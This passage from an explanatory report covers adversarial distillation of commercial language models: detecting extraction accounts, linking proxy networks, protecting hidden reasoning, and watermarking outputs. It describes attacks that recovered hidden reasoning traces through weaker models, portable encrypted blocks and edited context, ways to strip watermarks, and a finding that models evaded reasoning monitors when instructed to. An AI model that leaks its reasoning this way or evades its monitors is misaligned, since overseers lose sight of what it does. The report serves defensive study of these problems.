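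PRADA, a detector that Mika Juuti and colleagues published in 2019, looked for signs of extraction in each customer's queries to an image classifier. For every new image, it measured the distance to the most similar earlier image that the classifier had put in the same class. In ordinary use, these distances roughly followed a bell curve. Attacks at the time relied on artificial images, many made by slightly altering earlier ones, so their distances followed a different pattern. PRADA raised an alarm when a statistical test showed that a customer's distances no longer fitted the curve. In tests, it detected every attack and raised no false alarms.

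An extractor that used natural images would be much harder to detect this way, because its queries would resemble an ordinary customer's. The equivalent for language models is relaying customers' requests, as Moonshot and DeepSeek did. A provider might still notice that one supposed developer wrote in a dozen styles about unrelated projects, but requests from a legitimate company that runs a public chatbot would vary in the same way.

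At this level, the provider often doesn't have enough evidence to ban an account, but it has enough to lower its limits, ask for an identity document, or ask what the traffic is for and compare the explanation with the account's history.

### Linking the accounts of one operator

Proxy networks make each account's behaviour look ordinary, so the best evidence against them is often that supposedly separate customers act together. Anthropic thought the identical patterns and coordinated timing of DeepSeek's accounts suggested load balancing, in which software distributes a queue of requests among many machines or, in this case, accounts. Load balancing speeds up the work and lets it continue when one account fails. It also makes the operation harder to notice by keeping each account's volume low. But accounts that share a queue may start and stop together, which can expose the operation. The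 operator could hide this with random delays or separate schedules, but collection would be slower.

Moonshot's accounts were of different types and reached Claude by several routes, which Anthropic says made the campaign harder to recognise as one operation.

Linking accounts also has a base-rate problem, because there are so many pairs to compare. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs. If two unrelated accounts have a one-in-a-million chance of matching on some detail, about 500,000 pairs will match by accident. If the provider requires matches on two independent details, each equally rare, it should expect fewer than one accidental match. Details of real accounts are rarely that independent, since colleagues often share a payment card, a network and working hours.

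Links are more useful in combination with the flags on individual requests. In the assumed example, 9,000 correct flags and 10,000 false alarms give odds of 0.9 to 1 that a flagged request is extraction. Suppose that the account behind the request also shares a payment method with other flagged accounts, and that this is 50 times more common among extractors than among honest customers with a flag. If so, the odds rise to

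$$0.9 \times 50 = 45 \text{ to } 1,$$

a probability of about 98%. That would pass the 91% threshold for a ban. The factor of 50 is an assumption, and a provider would have to estimate it from accounts it had already investigated.

Once investigators have recognised part of a network, they can search for the rest, as OpenAI did after the July spike. Such searches can also catch bystanders, such as people who copied the same prompt from a public guide. The Tribune reports that OpenAI banned or restricted fraudulent accounts, tightened its signup and infrastructure controls, and expanded its monitoring for related networks. OpenAI disrupted the wider cluster of more than 15,000 users within four days of the first spike, but almost four weeks after the activity began. An operator that never sent a sudden burst of requests might have stayed active longer.

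Anthropic reports that it has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation campaigns. Its bans "sometimes" come within two hours, but the typical time is unclear. OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, which measures how much work its detection teams do but not how accurate they are. The number would rise if detection improved, but also if there were more false alarms, if operators replaced each banned account with two new ones, or if extraction grew. Asianet Newsable reports that the pace of distillation activity increased significantly over the summer. If OpenAI acted against 10,000 accounts a week and was right 99% of the time, it would still wrongly penalise 100 customers a week, or over 5,000 a year.

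Providers have a financial reason to avoid such mistakes, since each wrongful ban loses a paying customer, but also to leave profitable suspects alone. The Tribune reports that Anthropic acknowledges turning away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic from malicious networks. At the 9,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange estimated earlier, each trillion tokens would be about 40 million to 110 million exchanges.

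### An accusation against a customer

On 24 November 2026, an anonymous user of the technology forum Hacker News asked how a company could prove that it was not distilling Anthropic's models. The user wrote that Anthropic had accused their firm of collecting Claude's answers to train a model and had given it 24 hours to show otherwise. The user said that the firm trains no models, and suggested that the accusation might have been caused by automated benchmarks, which the firm runs whenever it changes its AI settings, to check that nothing has got worse.

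Nobody has verified any of this. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* that the user did not publish Anthropic's message or post again in the discussion, and that Anthropic had not commented publicly by 26 November. The post's more than 450 votes and almost 100 direct replies show that developers worry about such accusations, but not that this one happened. Another user in the thread reported a smaller problem, a flag for "reasoning extraction" triggered by a software agent doing harmless work on tax forms.

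The explanation in the post is at least plausible. Cornelißen points out that a regression test, which checks whether a product still works after a change, may look much like distillation, since a program sends many similar requests and systematically saves the answers. Anthropic's terms do not forbid testing a product with the answers, but they do forbid training on them without permission. The two uses differ in what the customer does with the answers, and the provider can see only the requests.

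The logs might still help a provider tell extraction from repeated testing. A test suite of 500 fixed prompts that runs 40 times produces 20,000 requests but only 500 different prompts. An extractor has little use for 40 answers to the same question. Even if it asked for eight solutions to each problem and kept the best one, 20,000 requests would cover 2,500 problems. Counting distinct prompts would not prove a customer innocent, but it is an easy check for a provider to make before threatening one.

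Several commenters suspected leaked API keys instead. Anthropic's September report found that stolen keys most often come from legitimate customers who accidentally exposed them in public code, apps or chatbots. An extractor who uses such a key makes the key's owner look responsible, and Anthropic's commercial terms hold customers responsible for all activity under their accounts. An honest firm could therefore be accurately told that extraction took place on its account, even though someone else did it. This weakens the case for an immediate ban, because replacing the key would stop the extraction and keep the customer.

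Cornelißen advises firms to check whether the traffic matches their own operations and to replace their keys. Firms can also prepare for an accusation by using separate keys for products, tests and benchmarks, and by logging the volume and purpose of their requests. In a dispute, they could then show which program sent the traffic and provide the history of its code. This evidence would explain the requests but could not prove that nobody had trained a model on the answers, because a firm that trains no models has no training records to show.

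A 24-hour deadline would make even that limited defence difficult, especially for a small firm whose only engineer is away. A fairer procedure would name the key and the dates and describe the suspicious pattern in general terms. It would also put a low usage cap on the account while a person reviewed the reply, so that a real extractor would gain little from the delay. The provider would still have to withhold some detail, because explaining exactly what triggered the flag would teach extractors how to avoid the next one. The firm in the post may have faced this problem if Anthropic told it only that it was suspected of distillation.

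### Sharing indicators between companies

When one provider closes an operator's accounts, the operator can move to another provider, so the companies also warn each other. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are sharing information on how to prevent adversarial distillation, according to Built In's *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other labs, cloud providers and the authorities. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI gave its findings about the July campaign to government information-sharing channels and to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes all three companies. According to the same report, OpenAI also worked with third-party providers to disrupt accounts whose activity passed through their services.

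An indicator is information that helps others recognise the same operator, such as a server's address, a payment detail or the text of a prompt template. A company that receives a template can search its own logs for it and may find a campaign it had missed. Other companies' observations can also strengthen an attribution, as they did for some of Anthropic's in February.

Most indicators soon stop being useful, because an operator can replace email addresses and virtual cards as quickly as Alibaba replaced its banned accounts. A prompt template may last longer because the extractor has already found that it works, but software can reword it. Acting on internet addresses alone is risky because residential proxies route traffic through ordinary households' connections, so a provider that blocked every address on a shared list would also block some of the people in those households.

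The companies also have reasons to limit what they share. Full conversations would give investigators the best evidence, but they may contain personal data, especially when the extractor has relayed real customers' requests. Some would also reveal business secrets to a competitor. If rival companies agreed on whom to refuse service, they could violate competition law. It is safer to exchange templates and technical details and let each company decide for itself, although the recipient of a warning then can't fully check the evidence behind it.

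If a provider wrongly suspects a firm and shares an indicator, the mistake spreads to the providers that receive it. Cornelißen recommends that firms test a second AI provider before they need one. Such a backup protects a wrongly accused firm only if the second provider investigates for itself instead of treating the first provider's suspicion as proof.

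## Hiding and protecting the model's reasoning

Detection will always miss some extraction, so providers also try to give extractors less to train on. Customers need the model's answers, but most can manage without its full reasoning trace. Anthropic described transcripts of Claude's reasoning as "the most valuable kind of data" for distillation, according to the Tribune. The Frontier Model Forum counts attempts to collect such reasoning among the most urgent methods of adversarial distillation.

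### Why a trace teaches more than an answer

If a student model sees only that 17 × 24 = 408, it learns one fact. If it also sees the teacher split 24 into 20 and 4, work out 340 and 68, and add them, it learns steps that work for other numbers. For a question $x$, a trace $t$ and an answer $y$, a student trained on both learns

$$p(t, y \mid x) = p(t \mid x) \times p(y \mid x, t).$$

The second factor is easy to learn, because a finished trace usually contains the answer. The first covers a long trace, but each step is small and follows from the text before it. A student trained only on answers has to learn $p(y \mid x)$ directly, so on a hard problem it has to guess at everything the teacher worked out between the question and the answer.

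Traces also record mistakes that final answers leave out, such as the designs the teacher tried before it produced working code and how it determined that they would fail. Xint, a company that uses AI to find software vulnerabilities, argues that raw reasoning is much richer training data than final answers because it includes abandoned approaches and corrections, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*.

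### Summaries and encrypted blocks

The simplest protection is to return only the answer. But then a customer can't tell why the model took two minutes or where it went wrong, so providers usually offer a reasoning summary. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) measured the summaries of GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models. The median summary had about 592 tokens, and the hidden trace was typically about 4.2 times as long, which suggests roughly 2,500 tokens. For one question about vectors, the summary listed each step but left out all the arithmetic.

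A provider that shows only a summary of the model's reasoning still sends the full trace in encrypted form to the customer's software, which returns it with the next request. Anthropic's September report described Claude's customers as holding a reference for looking up the reasoning, but Anthropic's help page describes them as holding encrypted blocks, as OpenAI's customers do.

Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, explain that these blocks use authenticated encryption. Only the provider has the key, so the customer can't read the block. The block also carries a tag, a short code that stops matching if anyone changes the contents. In simplified form,

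$$\text{tag} = \mathrm{MAC}_K(c, a),$$

where MAC is the function that calculates the tag, $K$ is the secret key, $c$ is the encrypted trace and $a$ is any other information that the provider wants the tag to cover. The tag proves that the provider made the block. It doesn't prove that the block belongs in a particular conversation unless $a$ includes details such as the customer's account and the earlier messages.

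In July 2026, Panfilov and colleagues found that blocks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still worked in other conversations, on other people's accounts and, in many cases, with other models from the same company. They inferred that each provider used a single key for all its blocks. This portability let a customer switch to a cheaper model mid-task, and let the provider reroute a request, without losing the reasoning.

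### What researchers recovered in August 2026

Portability also let Panfilov and colleagues recover hidden reasoning at all three providers through weaker models. Companies train their strongest models heavily to refuse to reveal their reasoning, but often give their small, cheap models less of this training. The secrecy of a strong model's reasoning therefore depended on whether a small model would refuse to reveal it. Claude Fable 5 was an exception because Anthropic's other models couldn't read its blocks, so at least one company could already restrict portability before the researchers reported the problem.

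The researchers had no original traces to compare with the recovered text, so they compared its length with the token count that the provider's API had reported for the hidden reasoning. On 120 programming problems, the two were about the same for most traces. A model inventing the text would be unlikely to match those counts so consistently, but a matching length doesn't prove that every word is right.

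The same weakness exposed other people's data. Developers often publish logs of their work with coding agents, including encrypted blocks that they can't read. Panfilov and colleagues decoded 315,320 blocks from public repositories and recovered 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials, such as passwords and API keys. Some of the personal information came from the model's memory and had never appeared in the user's input. In other cases, the developer had removed sensitive data from the visible text without knowing that the block held a second copy.

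According to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?*, the team also used the traces to look for signs of distillation. They put 90 questions to several open models and started each model's reasoning with the first few words of a proprietary model's trace. On some questions, Moonshot's Kimi K3 then wrote text strikingly similar to the hidden reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A DeepSeek model and Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines, showed no such similarity to Opus, which makes it less likely that all capable models reason in the same words. But the researchers said that their work "cannot causally establish distillation", and Kimi could also have learned the style from traces that other people collected and published.

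The researchers had warned the providers in July, and all three changed their APIs. Anthropic's spokesperson called the company's first changes "short-term mitigations". OpenAI's changes left a gap in a feature called compaction, which compresses a long conversation into an encrypted item so that the model can continue working. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Xint found the flaw in August and could still recover reasoning through it. OpenAI fixed it on 23 October and paid Xint $6,000. Xint didn't train a model on the recovered reasoning, so its work doesn't show how much a student model would have gained from it.

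Compaction was a separate route because it also lets a model read old reasoning. A provider has to protect every feature that does this, and the number of such features keeps growing as providers make long tasks practical.

### How the providers closed the routes

Anthropic and OpenAI have since made the blocks much less portable. On Claude Mythos 5.2, Fable 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, a block now works only for the account that created it or for a linked account, such as another in the same organisation. If anyone else sends the block, the API drops it and answers without it. This protects developers who publish their logs. It also makes bans more effective, because extractors can no longer keep a banned account's transcripts and process them through a new account. However, an extractor can still work on traces from an account that remains open.

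OpenAI blocked a similar method that had let someone holding another user's encrypted reasoning recover its contents. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI also strengthened protection between users, workspaces, organisations and model families.

Both companies now stop older models from reading newer models' reasoning. This addresses the weakness the August researchers used, because an extractor now has to get past a recent model's refusals instead of those of the weakest model available. Customers lose some freedom to move a long task to an older, cheaper model.

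The companies have also restricted changes to earlier parts of a conversation. Anthropic says users could get Claude to print its reasoning by editing what came before a thinking block. When a customer sends a thinking block back, Anthropic's API now checks that the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), tools and preceding messages are the same as when Claude produced the block. If they differ, the API returns an error or, if the customer chooses, removes the block. With GPT-6.2, OpenAI discards any reasoning that followed an edited message, according to OKDiario.

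Anthropic's rule against edits covers every account on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it covers only API accounts created since 31 August 2026. Exempting older accounts spares established developers a sudden change, but it gives extractors, who already buy accounts in bulk, a reason to buy or borrow older ones.

None of these restrictions helps if the model writes its reasoning into an ordinary answer. OpenAI therefore trains its models to recognise and refuse requests to do this, while still explaining their answers when a user has a legitimate question. Its output classifiers check streamed text and the data that a model passes to software tools, where reasoning could leak without appearing in the answer. In September, the company still planned further checks against leaks through tools and wanted to give models hosted by its partners the same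 protection as its own products. Until a provider does that, an extractor can look for the partner with the weakest protection, as with identity checks.

### The companies' own tests

OpenAI tested its repairs with automated attackers that were built on six models and adapted to the system's responses. In one set of attacks, they tried to recover reasoning from an earlier request, and in the other, they tried to expose reasoning from the current one. The table gives the average success rates that Asianet Newsable reports and the number of attempts per success that those rates imply.

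| Reasoning under attack | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards | Attempts per success, before | Attempts per success, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% | about 2 | 500 |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% | about 4 | about 111 |

The new safeguards cut the first route's success rate from 54.0% to 0.2%, a factor of 270. An extractor would now use the other route, which succeeds 0.9% of the time, so extraction takes about 60 times as many attempts as before. Collecting 1,000 traces, the size of the s1 training set, would have taken fewer than 2,000 attempts with the original safeguards and would take about 111,000 with the new ones.

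That calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. Real extractors search for a method that works and then repeat it, as the unnamed lab did after testing over twelve thousand requests on Claude. If a rate of 0.9% means that one method in a hundred nearly always succeeds, an extractor has to find that method only once and can then collect a trace with almost every request. OpenAI would have to notice the method and block it quickly. The success rate of the best attack would therefore be a better measure of a provider's risk than the average.

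OpenAI also changed the model and the safeguards at the same time, so the comparison doesn't show which measures helped most. OKDiario reports that the company is applying some of the improvements to GPT-6 Astra, so repeating the test on that model could separate the effect of those safeguards from that of the new model.

Anthropic has published a measurement based on real traffic. On 12 October 2026, it said that the number of reasoning tokens distillers extracted from Claude was "10 to 100 times lower than it was before", according to The Straits Times. This is the source of the reported 90 to 99% reduction in harvested data. The measurement is in one way more relevant than a laboratory test, because real extractors have money and deadlines. But Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises. If an extractor found a method that the classifiers missed, the tokens it took would not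 be counted, and the defences would appear to have improved.

Anthropic acknowledged that no highly sophisticated, persistent attack had yet tested the system, so the reduction mainly shows that the defences work against the methods extractors were already using. KultureGeek points out that the drop doesn't prove that the attackers gave up, or that they aren't using other providers.

Even a 99% reduction in traces can leave a large campaign with useful data. Alibaba's summer operation averaged about 1.6 million exchanges a day. If every exchange had produced a trace, and Anthropic's measures had stopped all but 1% of them, Alibaba would still have collected 16,000 traces a day. Copying one narrow skill could require far fewer. A lab that wanted hundreds of thousands of examples to train a broader student model would have to wait weeks instead of hours, which would give Anthropic more time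 to find the lab's accounts.

### What a student learns when the trace is hidden

These figures measure how many traces extractors get, not how much worse a student model becomes without them. To measure how much additional capability exact reasoning traces transfer, OpenAI trained two copies of the same pretrained student on a teacher model's work in coding and defensive cybersecurity. One copy was trained on the teacher's exact traces, and the other on what a customer normally sees, which is final responses, reasoning summaries and the teacher's tool use. OpenAI then tested both on cybersecurity benchmarks.

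After supervised fine-tuning, the student with the exact traces generally scored higher. OpenAI then trained both students further with reinforcement learning. After that, the student with the exact traces led only at the largest inference budget tested, which allowed the most computation for answering. The student trained on visible material did better at smaller budgets. Asianet Newsable reports more loosely that the advantage persisted at "higher inference budgets".

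OpenAI concludes that protecting reasoning can limit the transfer of cyberattack capabilities. The first result clearly supports this, but the second gives only partial support and fits two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have let the student that couldn't copy the teacher's reasoning develop much of it anyway, which would mean that a lab with enough computing power can partly replace the traces with reinforcement learning. Alternatively, the student trained on the exact traces may have learned to reason at length, as the teacher did, and done badly when a small budget cut that reasoning short. In that case, exact traces still give students an ability that shows only when the budget is large enough.

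A lead that appears only at the largest computation budget could still be important for the most dangerous uses, even if it is irrelevant to most commercial ones. Someone searching for a serious software vulnerability might pay for the most computation available, whereas a company answering routine customer questions wouldn't.

The study compares two kinds of distillation in which both students learned from the teacher, so the gap between them measures what the hidden reasoning traces add, not the overall effect of distillation. A small gap could mean that the traces help little, or that answers and summaries already transfer most of the ability.

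Zhang and colleagues provide evidence for the second possibility. Their method, Trace Inversion, trains a model to write a plausible reasoning trace from a question, an answer and, where available, a summary. The invented trace can be useful without matching the teacher's real reasoning, as long as it leads sensibly to the teacher's answer. DeepSeek had used a similar idea when it prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer, but Trace Inversion doesn't need the teacher to write the trace.

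Their teachers were DeepSeek's R1, whose real traces anyone can see, and GPT-5.4 mini, whose traces OpenAI hides. The students were two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The team tested the students on MATH500 (competition-level mathematics), JEEBench (physics, chemistry and mathematics) and LiveCodeBench (programming).

With R1 as the teacher, the researchers could compare the invented traces with the real ones. An inversion model that learned from a much weaker reasoning model wrote traces about 81% as long as R1's. These traces scored 52.76 out of 100 for word overlap with R1's, on a measure that penalises both missing and extra tokens. Without the summaries, the score was still 49.01.

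The results with GPT-5.4 mini are more relevant to providers. On JEEBench, the Qwen student scored 31.6% after training on traces that the inversion model invented from GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries. It scored 19.7% after training on real traces from a weaker model, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of R1 that had supplied the inversion model's training examples. The improvement suggests that the invented traces contained useful information about GPT-5.4 mini's problem-solving, even though OpenAI had hidden its reasoning.

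That baseline is low, however. A serious lab wouldn't have to rely on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, because it could use the full R1's traces, which are freely available in public datasets. A comparison with the weakest open traces doesn't show how much such a lab would gain by adding GPT-5.4 mini's outputs to the best ones.

The largest reported gain needs even more caution. The Llama student scored 52.4% on MATH500 after training with traces from an inversion model based on the full R1, against 16.4% after training on GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries. But Meta, which makes Llama, reported that the original model scored 51.9% on MATH, the larger benchmark from which MATH500 comes. The test settings may have differed, but most of the 36-point gap could reflect damage from training on short answers rather than new ability from the invented traces. Zhang and colleagues noticed the same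 kind of damage with Qwen, whose MATH500 score fell from 71.2% to 61.0% after training on answers. The smaller gain on JEEBench is therefore better evidence that Trace Inversion transfers reasoning ability.

In some tests, students learned more from invented traces than from real ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because real traces contain backtracking and dead ends, while invented ones usually go straight to the answer. Xint considers the same dead ends valuable. A small student may benefit more from a clean demonstration, while a larger one may have the capacity to learn from the corrections. This would fit OpenAI's finding that the advantage of exact traces depended on the inference budget, but neither study tested this explanation.

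Together, the two studies suggest that hiding the trace makes distillation less effective but doesn't prevent it. The benefit should be largest against an extractor that can fine-tune a model but lacks the resources for much reinforcement learning. The companies in the 2026 disclosures are among the least likely to have that limitation, because several train large models of their own and DeepSeek had already used large-scale reinforcement learning for R1.

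Yet those companies worked hard to get exact traces. Moonshot and DeepSeek replayed reasoning across sessions, according to Anthropic, and Zhipu used hundreds of thousands of exchanges to clean up the traces it had captured. They would have had little reason to do this if invented traces had worked as well for frontier models. Perhaps they overestimated the value of real traces, but their behaviour is some evidence that results from students with 7 or 8 billion parameters don't fully apply to larger models.

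A provider could also remove summaries. Zhang and colleagues found a small difference in word overlap, 52.76 against 49.01, which suggests that this would hinder an extractor only slightly, although they warn that the overlap scores may understate how much summaries help. Honest customers would lose their only view of how the model reached its answer, and the answers themselves would be no better protected. On the present evidence, removing summaries seems a poor choice for most uses.

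### What users and researchers lose

The most immediate burden of Anthropic's new rule falls on developers. Many programs shorten a long conversation by replacing old messages with a summary, insert reminders from the system, or change the available tools partway through a task. Under the rule, any of these can cause an error if it alters the text before a thinking block. A developer can let the API drop the block and continue, but Claude then works without that reasoning and may use many more output tokens, which the customer pays for. Anthropic recommends dropping blocks only until developers have updated their software, and it offers its own ways to shorten conversations and change the available tools. People who use Claude's chat service or its coding product don't have to change anything. Developers who leave old text unchanged also benefit slightly, because the API can reuse more of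 its earlier processing, which saves time and money.

Customers also pay for text they can't inspect. OpenAI's API reports how many reasoning tokens it bills for but shows only an optional summary of the reasoning. With GPT-5.4 mini, the summary is typically about a quarter as long as the full trace. If a coding agent misunderstands an instruction, the summary may leave out the mistake. The customer can ask the model for an explanation, but the model writes it afterwards, and it may differ from the reasoning that led to the mistake.

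The privacy risk is harder for users to notice. They can't find and remove a password inside an encrypted block, so the safest way to publish a session log is to delete those blocks first. Account binding should protect newer blocks from other customers, but a developer who relied on it would also depend on every future repair working.

Hiding a model's reasoning deprives outside researchers of material that used to be public. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* notes that early research on reasoning models built on traces that Gemini has since stopped showing. The s1 experiment was one example. Researchers can still study open models such as R1, but their findings may not apply to the closed models that most people use.

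Losing access to the full reasoning matters most for safety research. Companies read their models' reasoning to look for signs of deception or sabotage, often with automated monitors. OpenAI says in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that keeping such monitoring possible is a core goal of its research. The company found that Astra-class models could evade its monitors when testers instructed them to, but saw no evidence that the models concealed their reasoning inside ordinary text. Outsiders who see only summaries can't check either finding, because a summary might leave out a suspicious sentence and the model that writes it could introduce errors.

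Publishing every trace would also create risks unrelated to distillation. Panfilov and colleagues found cases where a model refused a harmful request in its answer but included hazardous information in its hidden reasoning. A public trace would have given that information to the person who asked.

A provider could instead show complete traces to a small number of vetted researchers, under a contract that forbids training on the traces. Identity and end-use checks work better for a group this small than for millions of customers, because staff can examine each application and follow up on how the researchers use the material. An extractor might still pose as a researcher or recruit one, but traces from a few hundred test cases would be enough for many safety studies and of limited use for training a student model with broad abilities. The company would still decide who may examine its model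 and which traces they see, and researchers whose earlier findings embarrassed it would have good reason to want someone else to decide.

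## Watermarks and outputs that are harder to learn from

A provider that hides its model's reasoning still has to give customers the answers they pay for, and an extractor can train on those. The provider can change the wording of the answers for two different purposes. A watermark leaves the text as useful for training as before, but may let the provider show afterwards that a student model learned from it. Anti-distillation output is meant to make the text worse training data. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) states that watermarks help with attribution and legal recourse but don't prevent distillation.

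### The green-list watermark

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023 to hide a pattern in that draw. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, describe the method, which repeats four steps for every new token:

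1. The software feeds the last few tokens and a secret key into a hash function, which returns a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input.
2. It uses the number to divide the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a share $\gamma$ of all tokens, and a red list with the rest.
3. It adds a fixed bonus $\delta$ to the logit of every green token.
4. The model draws the next token as usual.

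The lists change with the preceding tokens, so a word that is green in one place is often red in another, and a reader sees no pattern. If the green tokens had a total probability of $G$ before the bonus, they afterwards have

$$G' = \frac{G e^{\delta}}{G e^{\delta} + 1 - G}.$$

With $\delta = 2$ and $G = 25\%$, the green share rises to 71%. But if a single red token has a probability of 99.9%, because no other token would be correct, the green share only rises from 0.1% to 0.7%. The watermark is therefore concentrated where several words would do.

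To test a text of $T$ tokens, someone with the key recalculates the lists and counts the green tokens, $g$. Unmarked text should contain about $\gamma T$ of them by chance. The test measures how far the count is above that, in standard deviations:

$$z = \frac{g - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}.$$

Take 200 tokens with a quarter of the vocabulary on each green list. Chance would give 50 green tokens. If the text has 80, then

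$$z = \frac{80 - 50}{\sqrt{200 \times 0.25 \times 0.75}} \approx \frac{30}{6.12} \approx 4.9,$$

and unmarked text would score that high only about once in two million tries. With the same 40% share of green tokens in a text of 50 tokens, $z$ would be just 2.4, which happens by chance about once in 140 tries. Short texts are hard to test for this reason.

The Gemini chatbot uses a different method, SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. The software draws a batch of candidate tokens from the model's own probabilities, and secret functions give each candidate a series of zeros and ones. It then compares the candidates in pairs, keeping the one with the higher value in each round, until one token is left. A detector recalculates the values of the chosen tokens and checks whether their average is higher than expected for unwatermarked text. Because every candidate comes from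 the model's ordinary distribution, SynthID-Text alters the model's choices less than the green-list method, which pushes the model towards words it would otherwise have chosen less often.

### How a student inherits a watermark

Tom Sander and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model trained on watermarked text picks up the watermark, and called such text "radioactive". This happens without access to the key or the lists, because the student learns which tokens tend to follow which, and the watermark changes those patterns.

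Pan and colleagues looked at why the student learns the watermark so readily. They compared how training had changed the student's next-word predictions across 1,000 passages ending in "the". The changes that came from the teacher's knowledge varied with the subject of the passage, but those that came from the watermark were nearly the same throughout, because in this experiment the green list depended only on the preceding token. The student was therefore trained on the same small bias thousands of times, in otherwise unrelated sentences.

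A provider that wants to find the watermark in a suspected student needs its own key, some access to the student, and a lot of text, because the student may inherit only part of the bias. Suppose 40% of the tokens in the teacher's text are green and only 26% in the student's, compared with 25% expected by chance. The student's excess over chance is then a fifteenth of the teacher's. Since $z$ grows with the square root of the text's length, reaching the same $z$ takes $15^2 = 225$ times as much text. For a $z$ of 5, that is about 47,000 tokens instead of about 210, which is still easy to collect from a model with a public API.

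Access to the student's weights allows a stronger test. The tester can feed the student chosen passages and read the probability of every possible next token, instead of counting the words the student writes. Several labs accused of extraction publish their models' weights, so providers could often run this stronger test.

The formula for $z$ assumes that each token is green or red independently of the others, which isn't quite true of real text. In some of Pan and colleagues' tests of SynthID-Text, student models that had never been exposed to a watermark got a median p-value (the probability of scoring at least that high by chance) of 0.97 or more, when a well-calibrated test would give about 0.5. An error in this direction wouldn't cause a false positive, but with another key the error might go the other way. A careful provider would repeat the test with keys it had never used and check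 whether its real key scored clearly higher.

### What survives distillation

Pan and colleagues had GLM-4-9b-chat, a model from Zhipu, write 200,000 watermarked questions and answers, then fine-tuned a "student", a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, on them. (One of the researchers worked at Zhipu and another was an intern there. Anthropic has since accused the company of extraction.) The table gives the median p-values for samples of a million tokens from the student. Smaller values mean stronger evidence of the watermark.

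| Preceding tokens that determine the pattern | Green-list watermark | SynthID-Text |
|---|---|---|
| none (the same pattern everywhere) | below $10^{-25{,}000}$ | below $10^{-4{,}000}$ |
| one | below $10^{-2{,}500}$ | below $10^{-800}$ |
| two | about $2 \times 10^{-23}$ | 0.58 |
| three | 0.14 | 0.64 |

The evidence goes from overwhelming to nonexistent as the pattern depends on more tokens. A student often meets any particular pair of tokens but rarely any particular run of four, so it has little chance to learn what the watermark does there. However, a provider can't simply choose the top row, because a pattern that is the same everywhere is also the easiest for an outsider to work out and remove.

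Extractors can weaken the watermark signal by having another model rewrite the data before training. When the watermark pattern depended on one preceding token and the test used 30,000 tokens of the student's text, rewriting raised the p-value for the green-list watermark from about $10^{-78}$ to $10^{-7}$, which is still strong evidence. For SynthID-Text, the p-value rose from about $10^{-28}$ to 0.015, which is too high to be strong evidence.

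Rewriting also damaged the data. On MT-Bench, which grades conversation and problem-solving out of 10, the student scored 2.64 before any training and 4.24 after training on the SynthID-Text data. After training on the rewritten data, it scored 3.05, which is about three quarters less gain. Rewriting the green-list data removed a little under half of the gain. A better rewriting model might do less harm, but an extractor who already has a model that can rewrite frontier answers without loss has less need of those answers.

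This defence holds up reasonably well against rewriting, but Pan and colleagues also tested a method that counteracts the inherited pattern after training. That method removed the evidence in every setting, and no benchmark score fell by more than 5%.

Mixing data from several teachers also weakens the signal, even when nobody is trying to remove it. When half of the data came from a teacher with a green-list watermark and half from one with SynthID-Text, the p-value for the green-list watermark rose from about $10^{-28}$ to $10^{-9}$, and the p-value for SynthID-Text rose from about $10^{-10}$ to 0.003. Adding more teachers made detection harder still, while the student's performance stayed about the same. Labs that collect outputs from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at once would therefore make any watermarks harder to detect.

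The newest results are more encouraging for providers, at least when nobody attacks the watermark. *TextSeal* (2026) tested three watermarks by training a student with 3 billion parameters on marked reasoning traces. All three passed to the student, with evidence far above the usual threshold. The student improved on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, about as much as it did with unmarked traces, so the watermarks help providers detect extraction without hindering it. The testers had the student's weights, which may partly explain why they found a clear signal where Pan and colleagues sometimes found none, but the watermarks and data also differed.

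*Watermark Basins* (2026) tries to get closer to the harder case, in which the provider can only send questions to the student model. It starts with an experiment that uses the weights. The researchers trained the same base model twice, once on watermarked traces and once on clean ones. They then removed from the watermarked student's update whatever the clean student had also learned, leaving the part of the change that only the watermark explains. They moved the student's weights along this direction and measured how the evidence for distillation changed. This is a good way to study the effect, but a provider could hardly repeat it on a rival's product, because the provider would need a copy of the rival's model trained without the disputed data.

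None of this would catch an extractor that uses the teacher only to grade the student's attempts, as Anthropic says DeepSeek did with Claude. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) shows that a mark can pass through scores alone. If the teacher's scores slightly favour certain forms of answer and ways of solving a problem, the student drifts towards them, and someone who knows the code can test for the drift. The mark was still detectable after further training, though deliberate attempts to remove it weakened it more than further training did. The paper leaves building the mark into the grading model's parameters for future work.

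### What Claude's watermark could show

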